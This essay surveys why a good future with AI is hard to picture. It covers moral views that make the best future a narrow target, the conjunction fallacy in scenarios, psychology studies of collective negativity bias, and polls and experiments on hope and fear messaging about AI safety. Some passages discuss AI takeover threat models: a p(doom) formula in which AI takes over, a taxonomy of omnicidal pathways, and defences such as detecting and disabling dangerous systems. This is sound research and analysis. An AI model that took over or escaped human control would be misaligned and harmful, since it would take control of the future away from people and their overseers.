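Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these wrongs often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims, and that they came from moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources. They think the present is a moral catastrophe too, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. An opponent of abortion would point instead to the more than 70 million abortions a year, a socialist to extreme inequality, and many religious believers to a world that mostly follows the wrong faith. They can't all be right, but each thinks society has a terrible flaw that most people accept.

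To test whether wealth and freedom would be enough to end such flaws, the essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In this future, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people today would be delighted with it.

A future that seems good could still contain errors that its inhabitants never notice. If digital minds have interests of their own, owning them like software might be a wrong on an enormous scale. But giving them the vote could also be a mistake, because they might multiply until they controlled everything, and anything especially important in human values could then be lost. Or people might fill the world with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without friendship or knowledge. That would be close to ideal if only conscious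 experience matters, but it would waste nearly all the value the future could have had if friendship and achievement matter too.

Some items on the list are much more exotic, such as failing to strike a deal with whoever may be simulating our universe. A reader can dismiss those and still accept that a contented society may be making a serious mistake. The essay also suggests that an ideal world seems closer than it is because people often believe one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it.

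### Which moral views make the target narrow

How much a flaw matters depends on how one measures value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

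So anyone who rates common-sense utopia below 0.5 has to say the coin toss would be better, though they could still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. The authors admit this is hard to believe, but argue that most plausible moral views lead to it. They call a view "fussy" if it rates few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it rates many that way.

Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's wellbeing without limit, very few possible futures come close to the best one. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation in every galaxy might fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably much better than nearly all the others.

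An obvious remedy is to cap value, so that more of a good thing eventually stops helping, but this changes little in practice if the cap applies to the whole universe. The universe is probably vast and contains other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, and each extra galaxy still adds about as much as the one before.

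The cap could instead apply to humanity's own contribution, and be low enough for one happy solar system to get at least halfway to it. The treatment of suffering and other bad things then becomes critical. Suppose good and bad things have separate caps of the same size. A civilisation spanning 10²² star systems could be as good as possible almost everywhere but contain one star system's worth of bad things. Those bad things would get halfway to their cap and cancel half the value of everything else, so the future would not be mostly great.

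Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap produces an easygoing view. But on this view, if a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough good elsewhere to balance them, adding a single happy solar system makes it mostly great. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, the view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a hellish future would outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

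### Defences of an easier target

In the same discussion of the essay, the commenter OscarD proposed multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows with population, but more and more slowly. One extra happy solar system would then make almost no difference to a universe full of misery. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind, and that it avoids the tipping problem but keeps others, including a probable preference for near-term extinction. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

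MacAskill and Moorhouse reject averaging the ratings of different moral views as a way to handle uncertainty about which view is right, because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. In their example, three views rate common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, and the average of 0.53 barely counts as mostly great. About a century ago, astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who heard the news should have cut the influence of the view that puts no cap on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

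MacAskill has since proposed a capped view of his own in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, experiences add less value when many similar ones already exist, so the best future contains a huge variety of good experiences instead of endless copies of one. This removes the need to find the single best kind of life. But a future that left out most kinds of good experience would lose value, so it isn't clear that more futures would count as successes.

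Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* replies that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, with or without a cap. It follows John Stuart Mill, who thought people learn which lives are worth living through "experiments in living". If so, we should not expect a full description of a good future yet, or be alarmed that we lack one. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and should not commit to one now.

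Moorhouse doesn't think easygoing views are hopeless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he describes a person who only needs their own "neck of the woods" to go well and nothing repugnant to happen elsewhere in the universe. Others might want things that require very little sacrifice from everyone else, and get them through trade. He also warns against treating a low score as a bleak future. A world worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still have real joys and be far better than ours.

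Because of that last point, the narrow target explains only part of the difficulty. It helps explain why philosophers can't specify a near-best future, but most people who ask for a good future with AI would happily settle for common-sense utopia.

### Agreement on disaster

People who would settle for less than an ideal future still have to agree on what it includes. They agree more easily that extinction would be bad, because people with very different values would all lose what they care about. Support for a good future can fall quickly as its description gets more detailed. Suppose a description has ten details, and 90% of people like each one. If their objections are unrelated, only about 35% will like all ten. If the same people object every time, 90% will. Real opinions fall somewhere in between, since political and religious beliefs tend to be correlated. Consistent with this, Karnofsky's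 respondents rated single improvements above any complete utopia.

The details of an extinction story don't divide people in the same way. A reader may doubt that an engineered virus would kill everyone, or find killer drones more plausible, but will think extinction equally bad either way.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse gives the example of people who want the future to remain recognisably human and others who hope for radically different successors, perhaps AIs, with values of their own. Both groups want to prevent the obvious catastrophes, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next. Settling other stars would divide people too. Some environmentalists would keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which others would see as wasting nearly all of it.

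Even specialists find it hard to describe a good future with AI. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher MacAskill asked how humans and trillions of AI beings could live together ethically, and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like". His concept of viatopia, a state from which society could still reach many very good futures, is partly a way to avoid having to specify that society.

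Agreement about disaster is also limited. On some moral views, suffering matters so much that extinction would be better than a small risk of a terrible future. Loss of control is more contested than extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives, an outcome that others would consider a catastrophe. People can also agree that an outcome would be dreadful but disagree about how likely it is or how much to give up to avoid it.

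### Stories and probabilities

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having more stories to tell about bad futures doesn't make those futures more likely. They hold this view even though they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. One writer could fill a book with stories in which this happens, and another could fill one with stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the two outcomes equally likely. The prediction is improbable because it is so specific and nothing is pushing the world towards it.

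They then apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that a future that suits humans is one narrow possibility among many, and that current methods give people very little ability to choose what a superintelligence will aim for. Their case depends on the second claim, because a narrow target can be easy to hit if something steers towards it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of aeroplanes, which are common because engineers design them, even though hardly any ways of shaping metal produce one.

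Yudkowsky and Soares think the future would probably be wonderful if humanity avoided wiping itself out. MacAskill thinks survival is likely and that reaching a near-best future is harder. Both sides accept that good outcomes can be narrow targets, so that alone can't settle which of them is right. They disagree about how well people will be able to steer toward those outcomes.

Detail can also mislead, because it can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this "conjunction fallacy" in 1983. They told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In another experiment,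 one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States, while a second group estimated the probability of a break alone. The first group gave the higher probability, because the invasion supplied a cause that made the break more believable. People make this mistake much less often when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description.

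A detailed picture of the AI future is open to the same error. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 35% chance. This applies to the month-by-month disaster in *AI 2027* as much as to the treaty, inspections and pause in *Plan A*. But other routes may lead to the same ending, so the ending could be much more likely than the story.

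Catastrophe itself can require several things to go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need a separate explanation. Cappelen and colleagues describe four defences, any one of which would save humanity:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- the world bans the research;
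- powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

If each of four defences has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. They add that people readily call stories of destruction speculative, though stories of survival may be just as speculative.

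*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five pathways, according to whether states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody intends the killing. Survival requires preventing all five. If each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, humanity would have a 59% chance of escaping them all. Listing the dangers in this way makes survival look like the demanding outcome. It is equally legitimate to list the defences, which makes catastrophe look demanding instead. The choice of list can affect how likely each outcome seems without changing its actual probability.

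A formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines both framings:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two terms cover two ways an AI that has taken over could be unsafe. Humanity avoids doom if transformative AI never arrives, if it arrives but doesn't take over, or if it takes over but is well aligned and open to correction. In this model, only a takeover by a safe AI brings extraordinary abundance.

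With made-up values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the probability of doom is about 29%, survival 71% and abundance only 16%. A good future is therefore much more likely than a bad one if "good" means survival, but much less likely if it means abundance. People who compare a detailed utopia with a bare "everyone dies" are comparing a small part of the good outcomes with nearly all of the worst ones.

### When difficulty is evidence

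How hard a future is to imagine can still provide some evidence about how likely it is. If many capable people look hard for a workable route to a good future and keep finding the same obstacle, that obstacle is probably real. The *AI 2027* team's trouble with its hopeful ending is evidence of this kind, but only about worlds that fit the team's assumptions.

Failing to picture daily life in 2060 is weak evidence that the future will go badly. Nobody in 1900 could have described an ordinary working day in an airport, but they could not have inferred from this whether air travel would be safe. Airliner crashes are also easy to imagine, and any one of many faults can cause one. If an airliner had 1,000 essential parts that each worked 90% of the time, it would practically never arrive. If each part failed once in a million flights, it would arrive 99.9% of the time. The number of things that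 can go wrong is the same in both cases, so estimating the risk requires knowing how reliable the parts are and whether anything can take over when one fails.

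## How people imagine the future of their country or group

People judge the future of a country, or of a world with superintelligence, largely by what comes to mind, because they have no records to consult like those engineers have on how often aircraft parts fail. Psychologists have run experiments for decades on why bad events come to mind so readily. More recently, some have asked people to list their hopes and fears for their country, and counted the answers.

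### Why bad futures come to mind

Two reviews in 2001 collected evidence that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones of similar size. Roy Baumeister and colleagues called theirs "Bad Is Stronger Than Good", while Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman wrote of a "negativity bias". In an experiment Rozin ran in the 1980s, people rated a glass of juice far lower after someone dipped a dead cockroach in it, although they knew the cockroach had been sterilised. But no food, however delicious, makes a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. One repellent custom may put readers off a utopia much as the cockroach put people off the juice.

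The bias also affects what people read. Researchers analyzed tests in which the website Upworthy had shown different readers different headlines for the same story. They found that each extra negative word in a headline raised its click-through rate by more than 2%, according to the Survey Center on American Life (2023). Publishers who want clicks therefore have a reason to run bad news, which gives readers more examples of things going wrong.

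These examples matter because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973. This usually works, but it misleads people about anything the news covers heavily. People can't remember examples of an event that has never happened, so they try to imagine how it might come about, and the easier they find this, the more likely they think the event is. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic.

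In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether imagining an event changes how likely people think it is. They told students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who struggled to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. If the same is true of AI futures, asking people to imagine a good one could backfire, because those who fail may think it less likely.

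People judge their own past and future differently. PsyPost's *Our futures look bright because we reject the possibility that bad things* describes five studies by the psychologist Ed O'Brien. The more easily people remembered bad experiences, the unhappier they thought they had been at the time. But people who could easily imagine bad experiences in their future didn't expect to be less happy, and seem to have dismissed those possibilities.

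Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2017 that good things also resemble one another more than bad things do. They reasoned that many qualities are good in a middle range and bad on either side of it. A body can be too hot or too cold, for example, but healthy temperatures are all about the same. In one of their experiments, people thought of individuals they liked and disliked, and judged the ones they liked to be more alike.

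This might explain why a pandemic, a nuclear war and a machine dictatorship seem like three distinct stories, while a world of cured diseases and a world of abundance seem like the same one. It may also add to the impression that utopias are homogeneous. But the experiments dealt with people and words, and nobody has shown the same effect for whole societies. The effect also doesn't imply that people agree about what is good, since someone can find all their own friends alike and still not get on with another person's friends.

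### Hopeful for themselves, worried for their country

The most direct evidence about how people imagine their country's future comes from the future fluency task, a timed exercise that clinical psychologists first used to study anxiety and depression. *Staying positive in a dystopian future* (Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar, 2018) adapted it to countries.

In Deng, Rosenblatt and colleagues' version of the task, described in *People from the U.S. and China think about their personal and collective* (2022), participants have 60 seconds to type as many things as they can that they are excited about in the next week of their lives. Other prompts ask about their worries, the next year and decade, and their country, for twelve combinations in all. The researchers delete repeated and irrelevant answers and count the rest. If someone lists more worries than hopes, worries presumably come to mind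 more easily.

In a study of 691 people by Shrikanth and colleagues, American participants listed more hopes than worries about their own future, but more worries than hopes about their country's. Psychologists call the second result the collective negativity bias. It also appeared in a Canadian sample and when people thought about the distant future, and later researchers have found it in France and Turkey. Deng and colleagues repeated the task in 2019 with 40 students at a small university in South Carolina. On average, the students listed 1.6 more hopes than worries about themselves and 4.5 more worries than hopes about the United States.

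The wording may explain some of that large gap. The prompts about the country included the phrase "your country may be worried about", which encourages people to repeat the headlines. But other researchers used different wording and still found a bias.

In *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022) asked 477 people in Britain and 435 in the United States to list positive and negative events. Britons listed an average of 2.9 bad events in their country's future and 1.6 good ones, and Americans listed 3.0 and 2.0. The survey took place in March and April 2020, when the first Covid lockdowns had just begun, and people weren't especially hopeful about themselves either, listing an average of 3.1 good events and 3.2 bad ones in their own futures. They repeated the survey with 101 people, mostly British, in April 2022,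 after most restrictions had ended. Participants were still gloomy about their country, and the usual optimism about themselves had not returned.

People can expect a good life for themselves even when they think their country is declining. They think about specific risks in a similar way. According to *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality*, research on economic risks found that people were pessimistic about how many families would have money problems but optimistic about avoiding such problems themselves.

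Hirst and Topçu offer one explanation in *Scripts, Agents, and Interpretations*. People share a rough script for a typical life, made up mostly of pleasant events such as finding a job, marrying and having children. They have no such script for a nation. When researchers ask what happens in a typical country's history, people mostly mention wars and political conflicts, and they expect more of the same. Hirst and Topçu add that few people in the Middle Ages would have foreseen a capitalist world of nations, because they would have imagined variations on what they already knew. People also have no script for a society with superintelligence, so they may fall back on familiar conflicts when they try to picture one.

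The bias is weaker than the first studies suggested. In another study by Hirst and Topçu, Americans listed events in their nation's future and then rated only 39% of them as negative. Yao, Multhaup and Salter (*Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, 2025) gave 862 Americans four minutes to list future national events, without asking separately for hopes and worries. About half the events were positive, so there was no bias in either direction.

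*What lies ahead of us?* (Mert, Hou and Wang, 2022) suggests that Americans can imagine good events for their country, but that bad ones come to mind first when time is short. This would make a good future slower to imagine, but not impossible.

### Trying to make people more hopeful

If bad futures come to mind only because people have heard so many examples of them, a few examples of good futures should make those easier to imagine. Peña and Rajaram tested this in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*, using four experiments with American undergraduates. Most of the students first spent two minutes reading and rating examples of future events. Some saw positive examples, such as "significant decreases in suicide rates", and others saw neutral or negative ones. In some conditions, the researchers said the examples came from other students at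 the same university. Everyone then had five minutes to list worries about the future of the United States and five minutes to list things they were excited about.

The examples made no clear difference to the bias toward worries. Students who read positive examples from their peers then listed, on average, 6.6 worries and 4.8 hopes. In the largest experiment, with 498 participants, those who saw positive examples listed 6.5 worries and 5.4 hopes, compared with 5.5 and 4.8 after neutral examples. So the positive examples slightly increased the number of answers but left the balance much the same. Negative examples didn't significantly worsen the bias either.

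Peña and Rajaram conclude that availability can't be the whole explanation. They think the students may have drawn on a cultural script in which conflict is normal. One of the positive examples was an end to all wars across the nation, which a student could easily read without believing. But two minutes of reading is a weak treatment compared with years of news. The researchers also excluded about a third of the people they recruited for the largest experiment, some because they hadn't rated the positive examples as positive. And the students thought of about five hopeful things in five minutes, so they were able to imagine something good.

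Talking to other people may make the bias worse. *Collective Future Thinking* (Li and Szpunar, 2020) reported that people raised more worries about their country when they discussed its future with others. The paper is a conference abstract and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding is correct, workshops on the future of AI might produce gloomier pictures than their members would alone.

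News about the present seems to influence how people imagine the future more than examples of possible futures do. Mert and Wang (2025), in *Why do Americans foresee a grim future for their country?*, showed Americans positive, negative or neutral news and then asked them to imagine future events. The negative news made people more pessimistic, partly by making them think the country was doing badly. People may therefore infer their country's future from its current condition. If so, a hopeful scenario would do little to make readers more optimistic when they think things are already going wrong.

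Opinion polls show that the national mood can change within a few years. In December 2025, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% of Americans thought their country's best years were behind it, while 40% thought they were still ahead. Smith, Cooperman and Deane report that Pew's surveys found an almost even split on a different question, with 48% optimistic about the country's future and 51% pessimistic, and that most people felt "hopeful" about the future in general.

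Americans are still mostly pessimistic about 2050, but less so than in 2023. Axios' *America approaches 250 with its best days in doubt* (2026) reports that the share expecting less political division rose by 12 percentage points and the share expecting a stronger economy rose by 11.

### The Chinese exception

Chinese participants don't show the collective negativity bias. The most detailed evidence comes from *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal* (Wang, Mert and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had usually asked each person about both their own future and their country's. Wang and colleagues worried that this might lead patriotic participants to make their country's future sound as good as their own, so they randomly assigned each person to imagine only one.

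The participants were 226 students at Peking University and 220 adults recruited from a website for paid online tasks. 107 students and 98 adults imagined China's future, and the rest imagined their own. Each participant described one specific event in the next week, one in the next year and one in 10–15 years, then rated each from 1 (very negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very positive). The table compares their average ratings with those that Mert and colleagues collected from Americans and Turks using the same scale.

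| Participants and future | Next week | Next year | 10–15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese students, own future | 4.84 | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Chinese students, China's future | 4.83 | 5.31 | 5.67 |
| Chinese adults, own future | 5.38 | 5.87 | 5.74 |
| Chinese adults, China's future | 5.22 | 5.52 | 5.79 |
| American students, US future | 3.68 | 4.99 | 4.65 |
| American adults, US future | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.51 |
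| Turkish adults, Turkey's future | 3.54 | 4.14 | 4.66 |

In both Chinese groups, the difference between personal and national events was small enough to be due to chance. The students rated national events 10–15 years ahead at 5.67 on average, and the adults rated them at 5.79. The Americans and Turks were less positive but still rated the distant future above neutral on average. Their individual ratings varied widely, so an average of 4.5 doesn't mean that most people expected something mildly pleasant.

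The two papers probably don't provide independent evidence about China. Mert and colleagues report the same numbers of Chinese participants and nearly identical ratings, so both papers very likely used the same people's answers. But Yao and colleagues surveyed another 686 Chinese adults in August and September 2022, who rated about nine in ten of the events they imagined for China as positive. When Deng and colleagues gave the fluency task to 38 students in Wuhan in 2019, the students listed about as many hopes as worries, both for China and for themselves. None of these groups was pessimistic about the country, but whether they appeared very hopeful or balanced seems to depend on the method.

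Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Satisfaction with the country.** Mert and colleagues found that Chinese students thought their country was doing much better than American students thought theirs was. This accounted for part of the difference in their expectations.
- **National identity.** Chinese participants said their country was a more important part of who they were. In *Springer Nature Communities' Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, the researchers behind the fluency study suggest that people in China see their own future and the country's as closely linked. This could explain why the two look alike, but not why both look good.
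- **The news.** Chinese official media tend to present events positively, while Western outlets emphasise bad news.
- **Dialectical thinking.** This is a tendency to accept contradictions and expect change. Yao and colleagues found more of it in China than in the United States, but the Chinese participants who thought most dialectically listed slightly fewer positive events. It may help explain the balanced answers in Wuhan, but not strong optimism.

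A sense of control doesn't explain the difference either. American participants were less hopeful, even though they thought their country had more control over its future than Chinese participants thought theirs had.

Some people may also have held back criticism of China. Wang and colleagues accept that assigning each person to one future reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even people asked only about the country could censor themselves. The instructions may also have made answers more positive, because they asked for events that were plausible given the country's plans, and a government's published plans usually describe successes.

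The data are from 2020, when China was recovering from the first wave of Covid and the United States still had high numbers of cases and deaths. Chinese participants may feel differently now. Wang and colleagues say events such as the trade war between the two countries could have changed people's expectations, and they recommend asking again at several points in time.

These results make it hard to argue that people in general struggle to imagine a good future for their society. The bias may be common in several Western countries and Turkey, but the available evidence suggests that people in China, which leads the world in AI along with the United States, imagine their country's future quite positively. Universal features of the mind, such as the stronger effect of bad events, can't explain that difference on their own.

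These findings don't show that China would find it easier to cooperate on safe AI. Someone who is hopeful about China's future may imagine China ahead of every other country, and a hopeful American may imagine the United States ahead. Both would count as optimists in these studies, although their hopes conflict. The participants were students and members of the public, and officials who negotiate agreements or engineers who build AI might answer differently.

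### From national futures to AI

The fluency task measures how many things people can name, but not how much detail they have imagined. "Significant decreases in suicide rates" counts as one hopeful item, and a participant doesn't have to explain what caused the decrease or how life has changed. A person with only one hope for the future might have thought it through in detail.

Participants in these studies also mostly imagined events from a familiar world, such as elections, economic crises, festivals and the end of the pandemic, usually within the next 15 years. In a post-AGI future, there might be no ordinary jobs, and AI systems might run much of the government. People can't picture such a world by changing only one thing about the present.

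None of these studies of national futures asked specifically about AI. The closest evidence comes from Mert and colleagues, who sorted the imagined events by subject. Science, technology and space made up 28.3% of the events that Chinese students imagined 10–15 years ahead, but only 9.7% of those that American students imagined. Across all three periods, Chinese students rated these events 5.87 on average, and American students rated them 4.89, which is still somewhat positive. The numbers are small, with about 30 distant events of this kind from the Chinese students and 20 from the Americans.

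In a British survey published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal showed 1,078 people eight short visions of a future with AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two excited people more than they worried them, one in which AI made life easier and one in which it extended life. The other two hopeful visions caused more concern than excitement. But the participants were reacting to someone else's descriptions, and people may be less critical of futures they imagine themselves.

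In a better test, researchers would ask people to list their hopes and fears about AI, then describe an ordinary day in a world where AI had gone well and another in a world where it had gone badly. Independent readers could then score how detailed each description was. If people listed as many hopes as fears but described the good day in less detail, more lists of benefits would not solve the problem.

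## What hopeful and frightening messages do to public support for AI safety

Americans have more worries than hopes about AI, as they often do about their country's future. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% are more anxious than hopeful, 27% are more hopeful, and 26% feel both equally. Two thirds want more regulation, and 12% want less.

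Anxiety can't be the only reason people want AI regulation, because hopeful people want it too. Americans who often use AI are more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, yet 62% of them want more regulation. So do 57% of people who say they love the technology.

Other American polls from the autumn of 2026 found similar support for caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults, of whom 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their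 safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

Navigator Research asked people to pick the two things about AI that made them most hopeful and the two that concerned them most. Half picked health and science as a source of hope. The most common concern, picked by 44%, was safety and security, a category that covered scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity. This is weak evidence against the view that people agree more readily on what they fear than on what they want. But the pollsters wrote the categories, and "health and science" is broad enough to suit nearly everyone.

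### Do hopeful countries want less regulation?

Most of the world seems to feel better about AI than Americans do. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though people in Western countries were still very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

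How hopeful people appear about AI depends on the question. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, and no more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a later Pew survey in 37 countries that found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality.

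The best comparison of views on regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average rating was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in the UK, 5.40 in the US, 5.30 in Germany, 5.28 in Brazil, 5.07 in South Africa and 4.77 in India.

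China is also one of the most hopeful countries about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese result therefore counts against the idea that hope reduces the demand for rules. The Indian result fits that idea better, since Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies expect more benefits from AI than people elsewhere. Seven countries are too few to settle the question, and China's lead may be partly an artefact of how people answered. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the seven-country survey higher than people elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how Chinese respondents use rating scales.

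A second part of the survey avoided this problem by asking each respondent to choose between two invented regulations, nine times. Each regulation aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and small enough in China to be due to chance. People in hopeful countries may therefore want rules as much as anyone, but want them to promote the technology as well.

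Trust in government might explain how hope and support for regulation can go together, because someone who expects the government to keep AI safe can be hopeful about it because of regulation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), found that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, that trust is 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country in the survey. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were no more likely than others in the same country to want AI regulated. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation and had a stronger preference for safety over innovation.

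To learn whether hope or fear affects people's support for AI safety, researchers have to make people more hopeful or more afraid and see whether their support changes. Polls can't show this, because hopeful and fearful people differ in many other ways.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade by arousing fear, and a hope appeal is meant to persuade by showing that a good outcome is within reach. Johanna compared the two in an experiment with 1,200 American participants for a master's dissertation at Oxford. A random quarter read nothing. The others read one of three articles, all explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

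The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fear article rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The share who chose 1 was two thirds lower among those who read the fear article than among those who read nothing. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which may have limited its effect.

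Johanna then asked about two policies. All three articles raised support for the first, a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hope article raised it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for the second policy, a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers who felt more afraid supported a pause more, while those who felt more hopeful supported it less.

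People may see a pause as an emergency measure and find it less necessary after reading that researchers are making progress. They could still want a regulator to make sure that progress continues. If so, the best message depends on the policy, and someone campaigning for a pause has more reason to frighten people than someone campaigning for a regulator.

The hope article described ways to avoid disaster, not a good future with AI, such as cured diseases, shorter working weeks or daily life after superintelligence. The experiment therefore didn't test whether describing a good future would increase support for AI safety. The hope article seems to have increased support for the agency at least partly because its readers were more likely to think that regulation would be effective. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have been the reason, and feeling afraid also made people more likely to support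 the agency.

Johanna advises caution about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had to be done in one summer. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of AI risk, also pointed out that the study used only one article of each kind. One article might have been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to hope or fear, such as better examples.

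### Fear with a remedy

Psychologists call the belief that a remedy would work "perceived efficacy", and it has been central to research on fear appeals for decades. In a model that Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people who hear about a threat first judge whether it is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to reduce the danger, while those who don't may try to reduce their fear instead, for example by deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

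In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they included assurance that the recommended action would help or that people were able to take it. But they had some effect without such assurance, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired.

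Many of the experiments concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. Hardly anyone can make AI safer alone, so a message about AI has to convince people that a law or treaty would work and that governments would enforce it.

People's opinions of planned laws may also affect their support for regulating AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements for AI was strongly correlated with whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. This doesn't show that opinions of the rules changed support, because people who dislike all regulation would naturally call the planned rules too strict.

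American focus groups in the summer of 2026 tested messages that combined a danger with remedies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment.

Engagious names no sponsor and gives no sample size, but the aim was plainly to find a persuasive case for safety rules. The script began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered catastrophic risks and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

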